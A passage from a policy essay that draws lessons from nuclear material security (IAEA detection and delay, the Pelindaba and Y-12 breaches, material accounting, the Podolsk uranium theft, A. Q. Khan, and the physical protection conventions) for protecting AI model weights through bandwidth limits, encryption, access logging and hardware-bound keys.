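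The IAEA uses the term "critical detection point" for the last sensor that still gives the guards enough time to respond. Here it is the sensor on the building door. Sensors sometimes miss people, so designers work with probabilities. If the yard sensor catches 80 per cent of intruders and the door sensor 90 per cent, the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the guards get a timely alarm 98 per cent of the time. The vault sensor doesn't count, however good it is, because its alarm would come too late. If the guards then win 90 per cent of the fights they arrive in time for, the system works 0.98 × 0.9 = about 88 per cent of the time. Designers repeat this calculation for every route to the target and judge the site by the route where the system is least likely to work.

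The multiplication is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. If both run off the same cable, a thief who cuts it disables both, and the 98 per cent chance of detection falls to zero. Designers therefore use defence in depth, in which a thief must defeat several protections in turn, preferably by a different method each time. A lock, a camera and a guard provide more depth than three identical locks.

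### Insiders

Barriers hardly slow down an employee whose badge opens the doors. The IAEA lists three advantages insiders have: access to the site, knowledge of how its protection works, and authority over other people. A guard supervisor, for example, could tell a guard not to search a particular vehicle. An insider may also just pass information to outsiders beforehand and do nothing on the day of the theft.

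Under the two-person rule, nobody may enter the most sensitive areas alone. The second person acts as a sensor and may also deter theft. This works only if the second person understands the task well enough to notice something wrong and isn't involved in the theft.

Staff vetting makes a plot between two people less likely. If one in a hundred vetted employees would still help a thief, the chance that both people in a random pair would do so is one in ten thousand. That chance is much higher if employees can choose their own partners.

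Intelligence agencies use the same precautions for data. AI Frontiers reports that after Edward Snowden leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and introduced independent audits.

### Pelindaba, 2007

Pelindaba, near Pretoria, is South Africa's main nuclear research centre. It stores about 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from the country's dismantled bombs, behind an electrified fence about 11 kilometres long. Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, two armed groups cut through the fence about a mile apart.

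The fullest public account comes from the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative news organisation. The account relies on people familiar with a 98-page report that South Africa has never published. The head of the state corporation that runs the site commissioned the report from a former investigator at Kroll, a private investigations firm.

According to this account, the first raider disabled alarms, cut a communications cable and shut off power to part of the fence. His group then walked more than a kilometre to the emergency control centre. The supervisor scheduled for that shift used a wheelchair, but he had swapped shifts to go to a party. His replacement had brought her dog and her fiancé, an off-duty firefighter. The dog barked, the fiancé spotted the raiders, and she telephoned for help as they broke in. One of them shot the fiancé in the chest, but he survived.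 Both groups fled.

The Center for Public Integrity found that security forces never confronted the raiders. But a few days after the raid, the head of the corporation said that a guard had opened fire on the second group and driven it off, according to AFP's *Armed gangs target SAfrican nuclear facility* (2007).

The motive is also in dispute. The inquiry concluded that the raiders had special training and inside help, and were probably after the HEU. The South African government called the raid a routine burglary. Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* describes a secret South African intelligence briefing that suggests another motive, Chinese interest in a reactor design being developed at the site. By 2015 the police had charged no one and had never questioned the investigator's two main suspects.

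The raiders got through the outer layers before anyone raised an alarm, and the people who did were there by chance. The layers shared weak points, including one electrical box that controlled several of them. The security staff also failed. The corporation dismissed two guards who should have been watching the cameras, and the national regulator saw signs of negligence among the staff, according to the Sowetan's *NO THREAT TO reactor* (2008).

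Yet an IAEA team that visited in January 2008 found no evidence of a threat to sensitive nuclear areas, and called a security upgrade plan under way since 2006 an "appropriate basis" for protecting the site, according to UN News' *No evidence of risk at trespassed South Africa nuclear plant* (2008). The South African government had to approve the team's statement before its release. The first finding may well be correct, since the raiders never reached the vault, but this also means the raid did not test whether the vault would have kept them out. The second finding was about a plan that was already under way when the raiders entered and had not stopped them.

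South Africa later installed further upgrades, including fingerprint scanners at the entrances, and the United States paid $8 million towards them. When a reporter from the Center for Public Integrity visited in 2014, the scanners were out of order, and a guard waved him through a vehicle entrance. The same thing happened a few days later.

### Y-12, 2012

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It was reputed to be one of the most secure sites in the country, and its security budget for 2012 was about $150 million. On 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that stores the highly enriched uranium. They defaced its outside wall and beat on it with a hammer.

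The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) shows that the sensors worked and the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but they failed to check the alarms properly. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders although they appeared in the picture. Officers who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. The first officer to reach the scene noticed the activists only when they walked up to his car and surrendered.

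Nobody completed the detection, so the time the activists spent cutting fences did not help the guards. The incident shows that unarmed protesters could reach the last barrier before the guards had worked out what was happening. The activists never got inside the building, so it doesn't show that a thief could have taken uranium.

The Inspector General traced the failure to decisions made over several years. A fixed camera covering the spot had been broken for about six months because managers had put cameras in a category that permitted slow repairs. Guards were supposed to check in person while equipment was broken, and officials let this stopgap continue instead of pressing for repairs. The government had also dropped a planned delay barrier during the building's construction, which some officials said was to save money. Separate contractors ran the equipment and the guards. Members of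 Congress heard that frequent false alarms caused by animals may have "numbed" the guards, according to Oak Ridge Today's coverage of the hearings.

Federal officials had given Y-12's security high ratings based on quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments. An assessment in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023) quotes a second review by the department, which blamed weak oversight and bonuses for finishing projects early and under budget.

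Some of these problems continued after the scandal. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, an inspector who came to test the guards after the break-in found a copy of the next day's test in a guard's patrol vehicle. The department had to rewrite the test. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, cites a later audit which found that the site had spent more than $50 million on new equipment without a comprehensive way to integrate its security systems.

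The IAEA's evaluation guidance warns that having equipment doesn't mean an operator can catch a thief. A checklist can show that an operator follows the rules, but it is a poor measure of whether the protection works. For the most dangerous material, the agency wants operators to test the system against simulated attackers, often enough to produce meaningful results. One of its examples is a sensor that must detect at least 85 per cent of intruders, with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the sensor never misses, it takes 19 trials to establish this.

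### A limit on outgoing data

Nuclear operators already apply these principles to their computers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes monitoring for digital intrusions as a form of detection, and cutting critical control systems off from outside networks as a form of delay. An AI company can similarly delay the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data leaves its network, since a thief who has broken in still has to get a very large file out.

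A 2-terabyte weights file, somewhat larger than Kimi K3's, contains 16 trillion bits. Dividing this by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs to send it. Responding means noticing the transfer, confirming that it is not legitimate and cutting the connection.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send the file | Share sent if the response takes 2 hours | Share sent if it takes a week |
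|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | all | all |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 4.5% | all |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 0.05% | 4% |

At the highest transfer speed, the company has only minutes to stop the theft, but at the lowest it can still stop it after spotting it in a weekly traffic report. Limiting the transfer speed therefore delays a thief as a wall would, and costs far less. A thief who has only 4 per cent of the weights can't run the model, though he may learn something about its architecture.

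Delay without detection is useless at a uranium store, but it has some value for model weights, because public models catch up with the stolen model while the thief is still copying it. An undetected thief still gets the whole file eventually.

Y-12 suggests how such a limit could fail. Engineers sometimes have good reason to send out a large file, and someone has to raise the limit for them. If that person raises it every week, or forgets to lower it again, the limit gives little protection. An insider with the authority to raise it is in the same position as the guard supervisor who can cancel a search. A company could require two people to approve any change, or build the limit into hardware that nobody can adjust remotely. It should also expect false alarms, since large transfers are routine in a data centre. Staff who see many harmless warnings will stop checking them.

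An AI company can test its response to theft more easily than a nuclear plant can. It can start sending a dummy file of random numbers out of its network and time how long its staff take to stop the transfer. It could run 19 such trials in a month without telling the people on duty.

### Where the limit is weakest

The main difficulty is that a model in service has to send out data all day. Suppose each customer receives 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about 4 bytes each, or 1,600 bits a second. A connection of 1 megabit a second can then serve 625 customers at once. A service with a million simultaneous customers needs 1.6 gigabits a second, and at that speed sending out the 2-terabyte file would take less than three hours.

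The company can delay a theft longer by limiting each server's bandwidth separately. A server that holds one copy of the model and handles 5,000 customers needs only 8 megabits a second, and at that rate the file would take 23 days to copy out. That delay is useful, but the company has to watch every server, and theft is harder to detect because the normal traffic is large and varied. The model's answers can also reveal something about the weights. AI Frontiers mentions researchers who recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries, and quotes Nevo as saying there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract the weights.

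Compressing the weights shortens the delay in proportion. If each weight takes up 2 bytes and a thief can store it in half a byte, with some loss of quality, the 185 days fall to 46. Kimi K3's published file already uses little more than half a byte per weight, so a thief would gain less by compressing it. A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

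A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. A person who takes 2 terabytes from the server room to the car park in ten minutes moves data at an average of 27 gigabits a second, faster than any connection in the table. To guard against this, a company needs the older nuclear precautions of exit searches, locked equipment and the two-person rule. It can't simply ban disks, because a strict network limit makes them the only practical way to move large files for legitimate purposes. The draft SL5 standard therefore provides for encrypted drives.

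Most large services run copies of a model in several data centres, and the limits at these sites add up. Five sites that each allow 1 megabit a second allow 5 megabits a second between them, which cuts the time to copy the whole file from 185 days to 37. A thief needs only one complete copy, so the least protected site determines the security of the model, just as the worst route determines the rating of a nuclear store. The company also has to deliver each new version to every site, which requires either fast links between the sites or more disks.

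### Few copies, encryption and one-way links

The simplest response is to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. Restricting access would affect few researchers because, as Nevo told AI Frontiers, most laboratory work doesn't require reading the full weights. Keeping fewer copies has a larger effect on customers, because the company has less capacity at busy times, answers take longer to reach distant users, and a fault at one site interrupts more of the service.

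Encryption makes a stolen copy useless to anyone without the key. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and a thief with access to the computer might read them then. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts rated confidential computing the fourth most important area for work on AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights the eighth.

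Limits on outgoing data can't protect an encryption key, which can be as short as 256 bits. Even a connection of 1 megabit per second would send that in a fraction of a millisecond, so the company has to make sure the key never leaves the hardware. Hardware that protects the weights from thieves also slows research. Engineers often look inside a running model to find out why it is misbehaving, and the hardware prevents this unless the company builds in exceptions, which a thief might use.

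One-way links, such as the data diodes in RAND's data centre design, let a company bring data into a protected site without letting any out by the same route. Results still have to leave by another route, and if it has low bandwidth, researchers have to wait for them. At 1 megabit a second, 10 gigabytes of measurements from an experiment take 22 hours to transfer out.

Vetting is also slow, as Thiergart warned. A standard US government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, which could make many of the checks impossible to complete.

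All these measures are easiest to apply to a model that a company uses only internally, with a few hundred known users and no customers waiting for answers. Once the company sells access to the model, it needs more copies, more bandwidth and more staff with access to the servers, and each gives the security team less time to stop a theft.

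## Accounting for what is held and recovering what is stolen

If guards fail to stop a thief, the owner still needs to notice the loss and try to recover what was stolen. Nuclear plants detect losses through material accounting, in which they measure the material they hold and compare the result with their records. The method has limited precision, so a patient thief can take bomb material in amounts too small for it to detect. Model weights are even harder to account for, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

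### Balancing the books

At the end of each accounting period, normally a year, a plant measures all its material and calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 150 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 980, it should have 170 left. If it measures only 162, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for.

The significance of a difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material depends on the plant. The IAEA expects no difference where the material stays in separate items that staff can count, such as fuel assemblies, and any difference there needs an investigation. At a plant that processes powders and liquids, the two amounts almost never match, because instruments are inexact and some material sticks to the equipment. The measured amount can even be higher than the recorded one, so that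 the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

The IAEA judges how large a loss matters by the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. These figures are higher than the 2 and 5 kilograms that put a store in Category I because they serve a different purpose, which is to determine how often inspectors visit and what they check.

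Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded already. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to divide the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235.

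Even a loss of 8 kilograms is hard to detect at a large plant. The IAEA expects a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, to close its yearly balance with a standard error of about 1 per cent, or 10 kilograms for a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms a year. Measurement error alone would then produce an apparent shortfall of more than 16.5 kilograms about one year in twenty. If inspectors raise the alarm only above this figure, to keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, a real loss has to be twice as large, or 33 kilograms, to trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time. This is about four significant quantities of plutonium.

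Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the general formula for the smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect: 3.29 × the relative error × the amount handled between stock-takes. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cites an estimate of 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities, for the much larger Rokkasho plant in Japan.

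If a thief took 8 kilograms from the smaller plant, the alarm would go off only about one time in five. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold to 8 kilograms and catch half of such thefts, but they would raise a false alarm in about one in five years without a theft.

Monthly stock-takes would help detect a quick theft. About 83 kilograms pass through the plant in a month, so with the same 1 per cent error the smallest reliably detectable loss falls to 2.7 kilograms. A thief could still take two-thirds of a kilogram each month and have 8 kilograms by the end of the year, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Inspectors who add up the monthly results have a better chance of noticing it, unless the same faulty instrument distorts every month's figure.

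Accounting is also slow. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared group could turn plutonium metal into finished bomb components in seven to ten days. A yearly stock-take would reveal the loss long after that.

Lyman describes one such discrepancy at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, where plutonium powder stuck to the equipment and about 69 kilograms were unaccounted for by 1994. The sensors that measured the residue were off by about 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. It asked the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the residue directly. The operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public, and then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In November 1996 the operator announced that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for.

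At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the building. Several safety instruments were faulty, so the accounting staff were the first to notice, but it took them eight months. Accounting can therefore detect a large loss that other systems miss. It is much less useful against small thefts, and it can't detect a theft while it is happening.

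### The theft at Podolsk, 1992

Leonid Smirnov weighed and issued HEU at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow, where he had worked for more than 25 years. In 1992 inflation wiped out the value of his salary. He read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and decided to do the same.

Smirnov described his method to the American television programme Frontline in 1996. The institute wrote off around 3 per cent of its uranium as unavoidable loss from spills and residues. Smirnov worked neatly, lost less than the allowance and kept part of the difference. While his colleagues were out smoking, he would fill a small vial with about 60 grams of uranium powder, wipe it clean and put it in his pocket. The exit had no bag searches or radiation detectors. He emptied the vials into a jar on his balcony, and stopped after three and a half months because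 he had more uranium than the thieves in the article.

The institute never noticed the missing uranium. In the autumn Smirnov set off for Moscow to find a buyer, hoping for $500 to replace his refrigerator and stove. At the station he met some neighbours who had stolen batteries from their factory. The police came for the neighbours, arrested Smirnov with them and found the uranium in his bag. Investigators weighed it at 1,538 grams.

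In *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Camp, an analyst at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, counts 25 to 30 separate thefts and estimates that Smirnov took 1 per cent of the institute's uranium. If so, the institute held about 150 kilograms and allowed for losses of 4.5 kilograms, so Smirnov could have taken three times as much without exceeding the allowance. Camp thinks a two-person rule and stronger physical security would probably have helped detect the theft or prevented it.

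Tighter accounting might have helped less than it seems, because Smirnov kept the accounts for the uranium he was stealing. The uranium was 90 per cent enriched, so he had about 1.4 kilograms of uranium-235. That would be Category II material under the convention's table. But it is only about one-eighteenth of a significant quantity, and the IAEA's inspections are not designed to find a loss that small.

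Other Soviet plants had loss allowances too. A 1994 analysis quoted by PBS put the normal loss at Mayak, a large plant in the Urals, at between 0.08 and 0.85 per cent. At the upper figure, a plant could write off 8.5 kilograms for every tonne it processed.

### What the trafficking figures count

The IAEA records incidents like this in its Incident and Trafficking Database, which relies on voluntary reports from 145 states. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Trafficking or malicious use was likely in 359 of them (8 per cent), unlikely in 68 per cent and unclear in the remaining 24 per cent. Only 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the others involved radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, or contaminated scrap metal.

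The annual totals are a poor guide to trends. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), states reported 147 incidents in 2024 and 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. Only 34 states reported anything in 2025. Of the 147 incidents in 2024, the IAEA (2025) considered three likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

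Even stolen physical objects often go unrecovered. Almost 55 per cent of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database happened during transport. Nuclear Engineering International reports that nobody has recovered the material in more than 59 per cent of these transport cases, or roughly 240. Few of the missing items could contribute to a bomb. Thieves often take radioactive devices to resell them or scrap them for the metal.

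Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon have involved only grams. A few involved kilograms, the last of them in 1994, when Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of HEU in Prague. Large thefts may have stopped since then, or the police may no longer be finding them. The police found Smirnov's uranium only because his neighbours had stolen some batteries, so his case is a reason not to rely on seizures.

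A seizure proves that material has escaped from a plant somewhere, but it doesn't show how much more has escaped, and the traffickers police catch are probably less careful than those they miss. The IAEA describes most traffickers as opportunists with little technical skill, but says a few in the past decade seemed better organised and better funded. The agency does not know how many sales have succeeded. Potter and Sokova (2002), who studied trafficking from the former Soviet Union, already treated the reliability of the data as a separate problem.

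### A theft that leaves the original behind

The objection that weights can be copied contains four separate claims: an inventory check can't reveal a theft, one theft yields unlimited copies, nobody can recover stolen weights, and using the weights doesn't use them up.

A stock-take can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights. If a company has five copies of a model in January and five in December, its accounts balance, even if a thief made a sixth copy in June. Luch's accounts also failed to reveal a theft, but Luch could have improved them with better scales, a smaller loss allowance and a second person to check the weighing. More careful counting wouldn't help the AI company, because it can only count the copies it holds.

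The company can instead log every person and program that reads the weights. It can also compare the data leaving the building with the answers sent to customers, and treat any difference as the equivalent of material unaccounted for.

In the earlier example, a service with a million simultaneous customers sent out 1.6 gigabits a second, or about 17 terabytes a day. If the company could match this traffic to its answers only to within 1 per cent, a thief could hide 170 gigabytes a day in the difference and copy out a 2-terabyte file in 12 days. But computers can count bytes far more exactly than chemists can measure plutonium. If the unexplained difference were 0.001 per cent, the same theft would take more than 30 years. The thief would then need another method, such as hiding pieces of the file in answers that look genuine.

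An access log has the same weakness as the books at Luch if an administrator who can read the weights can also edit the log. A separate team should therefore keep it on machines that the administrator can't alter. A log also can't distinguish an engineer from a hacker who has stolen the engineer's password, but investigators can use it afterwards to work out what the hacker read.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have been confirmed since. The Meta and Mistral leaks became known because people posted the files online.

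That record is weak evidence about theft by states. The owner may not notice the copying, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. An intelligence agency that learns of the theft may say nothing to protect its source. A government that runs the stolen model on its own servers doesn't have to show it to anyone. If states had stolen weights three times, and each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that the public had heard of none of them.

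The record is better evidence about thieves who want an audience or customers. If a criminal had published the weights of a leading closed model, many people would have downloaded and recognised them within days. So probably no one has stolen such a model and released it openly, at least under its own name.

The AI industry would know more if it had something like the IAEA's database, which provides a minimum figure for known incidents. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance among all the work they considered. However, a company would have to notice a theft before it could report it, and noticing is harder than reporting.

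### Many copies, few servers

A thief can make a thousand copies of a stolen file of model weights at almost no cost, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is enough for roughly one bomb and can't be copied to supply more groups.

But each running copy needs its own chips, eight of the latest kind for a model the size of Kimi K3. A thief with 80 such chips can run ten copies at once, and an eleventh copy of the file would be no use to him. Chips therefore limit how much work any one thief can get from a stolen model. This limit matters most for uses that need many running copies, such as automated research or large numbers of simultaneous cyberattacks.

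Chips do much less to limit how many groups have the model. The thief can send the file to a hundred other groups, and each needs only one server, bought or rented, to run it. The claim about unlimited copies is close to true for dangers that a single copy can create, such as detailed help with making a pathogen.

Weights also aren't used up in an attack. A bomb's explosion destroys its uranium, so a group with enough for one bomb can attack only once, but a group with stolen weights can reuse them in later attacks. Each new attack gives investigators another chance to trace the group, which matters if it needs to stay hidden. Unlike stolen HEU, weights lose value as public models catch up.

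### Getting weights back

When the police took the uranium Smirnov had stolen, nobody else could use it. If they seized a disk with stolen weights, they couldn't know whether it was the only copy. Even if the thief said it was, testing the disk couldn't confirm that. States have promised to help each other recover stolen nuclear material, but similar help would achieve much less with stolen weights.

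In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examine how well the US government could handle several AI emergencies, including a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights. They warn that a leak or theft may significantly undermine the government's ability to respond, and they want protections in place before developers build such a model. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first. Putting deterrence first makes sense if a government can punish a theft but can't undo it.

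Recovery is still possible for a short time after a theft. If investigators reach the thief's server within hours, the thief may not have copied the file elsewhere. They could never be certain of this, but they might have good reason to be confident if the server's records showed no further transfers.

A company can also ensure that a thief gets only an encrypted file. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The manifest is for AI developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. At present, a developer's contract can forbid these customers to copy the weights, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it.

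Under the new standard, the weights arrive encrypted and the developer sets conditions for decrypting them. The customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a program that controls the decryption key. The machine's processors then sign a statement that ties this challenge to a fingerprint of the running software. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, nobody has revoked their certificates, and the statement is fresh. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker sends the key in a form that only that software on that machine can open. The developer can later withdraw access.

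Withholding the key works better than trying to recover a stolen encrypted file, because the owner doesn't need to find copies that won't run without it. The broker can also record every key it releases, which would give the developer a list of the machines that have decrypted its model. That list is the closest a developer could come to a nuclear plant's stock list, though it would include only machines that requested a key.

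The standard is an early developer preview. Its public demonstration runs in an ordinary program with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests that come with it check the procedure's logic but not the security of any real hardware, and they skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, says it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers.

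A more basic limit is that the broker relies on signatures made inside the chip. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can produce a valid signature on his own machine, and the broker will send him the decryption key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. Withdrawing access also doesn't help once someone has the decrypted weights.

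Even so, a thief who could otherwise have copied a file over a network from another country may need to get hold of an approved machine and attack its hardware, which takes time, equipment and physical access. Guards, locks and the two-person rule are useful against such an attack.

### The centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took

Plans for making nuclear material are more like model weights than the material itself is, because a thief can copy plans without taking the originals. Governments have protected such plans since the 1940s. The best-known failure is Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of centrifuge designs.

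A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, so that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges together through a company called Urenco. In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating secret German centrifuge documents into Dutch. India tested a nuclear device that same year, and Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister.

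A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and reported his suspicions. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, and in December he left for Pakistan and did not return. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so it could watch him. Whatever the reason, the authorities did not stop the theft even though people had noticed it. An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

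Khan brought back designs and knew which European firms made the parts. Pakistan set up an enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1976 and bought equipment from many of those firms. It was producing highly enriched uranium by the first half of the 1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Khan and his associates then spread the designs further, supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya from the late 1980s. In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later and handed over what it had bought, including drawings of a nuclear weapon. Khan confessed on television in 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him and placed him under house arrest.

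Inspectors could remove Libya's centrifuges, but they couldn't be sure of removing every copy of the drawings. Swiss investigators found centrifuge and weapon designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers in Khan's network. The Swiss government had the files destroyed in 2007, but officials later found copies in the prosecutors' archives. Nobody has been able to determine how many other copies members of the network made. Iran, meanwhile, had developed its own centrifuges from the design it bought.

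The Khan case therefore confirms most of the copying objection. One theft eventually helped four countries, the owners kept their originals, and no government could recall the designs. Governments have still kept trying to protect such information, because if they prevent a theft, they don't have to reverse it.

The difficulty of manufacturing centrifuges slowed the spread. A centrifuge rotor spins so fast that small flaws destroy it, and a plant needs thousands of machines. Pakistan, with Khan's help and a large budget, took several years to produce bomb material. Libya bought designs and parts for years but never had a working enrichment plant. Centrifuges also require special steel, bearings and motors, which customs officers could look for, and the *BBC China* seizure depended on this.

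Someone who steals model weights has much less left to do than Khan did. Customs officers can look for chips too, but the thief can rent them and have the model running within days or weeks. Governments would lose most of the time they had to act on Khan's purchases, so preventing theft matters even more for weights than it did for centrifuge designs.

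## International conventions and guidance, and what a convention on weights would say

A country can guard its own uranium well and still be in danger from uranium stolen somewhere else. Two conventions and a Security Council resolution therefore require states to protect nuclear material and prosecute thieves. No international body inspects how well states protect the material. A convention on model weights could reuse much of this law, but it would need signatures from the governments whose intelligence services are most capable of stealing weights.

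### The convention of 1980

In the early 1970s each state decided alone how to guard its nuclear material. In *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025), Nilsson, who ran the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, traces the change to 1977, when an advisory group recommended a convention. States adopted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) in 1979 and began signing it in March 1980. It entered into force in 1987.

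The Centre for International Law's *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) requires states to protect material only during international transport. A state must guard a shipment at the level set for its category from the time it leaves the sender's site until it reaches the receiver's. No party may export material, even to a buyer that has not joined the convention, without an assurance that it will have this protection on the way. Once the shipment arrives, the receiving state can store it however it likes.

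The rules on crime and recovery also cover civilian material within a country. Every party's law must treat theft, embezzlement, fraud and extortion involving nuclear material as serious crimes. Suppose a Belgian steals plutonium in France and the police find him in Japan. France can try him because the crime happened there, and Belgium can try him because he is a citizen. If Japan extradites him to neither, it must hand the case to its own prosecutors. This duty to extradite or prosecute is meant to leave a thief with no safe country, but it doesn't guarantee a trial, because the prosecutors decide under their own law whether to bring charges.

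After a theft, a state must warn the other states it thinks are concerned as soon as possible. Any party asked for help must assist in recovering the material "to the maximum feasible extent". But a state may withhold information that would endanger its security. It also need not report on the trial of a thief if both he and the material stayed in the country, as Smirnov and his uranium did.

### The Amendment, and why it took seventeen years

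In 1999 the parties began work on adding a duty to protect material within their own countries, which the Convention lacked. They adopted an Amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005, and it entered into force on 8 May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021).

The amended *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) obliges each party to protect civilian nuclear material in use, storage and transport, and to protect nuclear facilities against sabotage. Each party must pass laws, appoint a regulator, be ready to search for missing material, and apply twelve fundamental principles, including the graded approach and defence in depth. The amendment adds sabotage and smuggling to the list of crimes, and a state can no longer refuse extradition on the ground that the thief had political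 motives.

The convention requires states to apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and responsibility for protection rests entirely with each state. It also excludes material kept for military purposes, which includes most of the world's highly enriched uranium. The parties address that material only in one sentence of the preamble, where they express their understanding that its owners guard it strictly.

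The delay after 2005 came partly from the rule that two thirds of all parties had to ratify an amendment. The number of ratifications needed rose by two for every three countries that joined the original convention without accepting the Amendment. Many countries also had to change their criminal law first. The US Senate approved the Amendment in 2008, but Congress did not pass the necessary laws until 2015. Countries had no deadline, and those with no nuclear material probably saw little reason to hurry.

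States can act much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later. That convention was easier to accept because it mainly required governments to pass on information. Chernobyl was impossible to hide because the fallout crossed borders, whereas a stolen copy of a model might never be discovered. Governments may well not adopt a convention on weights until investigators trace an attack to a stolen model.

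According to Nilsson, the original convention had 165 parties and the Amendment had 137 as of April 2025, so 28 countries had accepted only the older, weaker duties.

The parties held the first review conference of the amended convention in Vienna in March and April 2022, a year late because of the pandemic. Neakrase (2025), in *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*, describes more than three years of preparation, much of it spent on rules of procedure and on whether to admit non-governmental organisations. A majority of the parties then asked for another conference within six years, and the IAEA plans to hold it on 5–9 April 2027. A majority has to request each further conference.

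Neakrase, who works for NTI, thinks senior officials have paid less attention to nuclear security since the last leaders' summit in 2016. Ministers at the IAEA's 2024 security conference could not agree on a joint declaration. She still recommends that the parties use the review conference to exchange experience rather than formally assess each country. That makes an agreed outcome more likely, but a country with weak security can attend without having its security examined.

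### The nuclear terrorism convention and Resolution 1540

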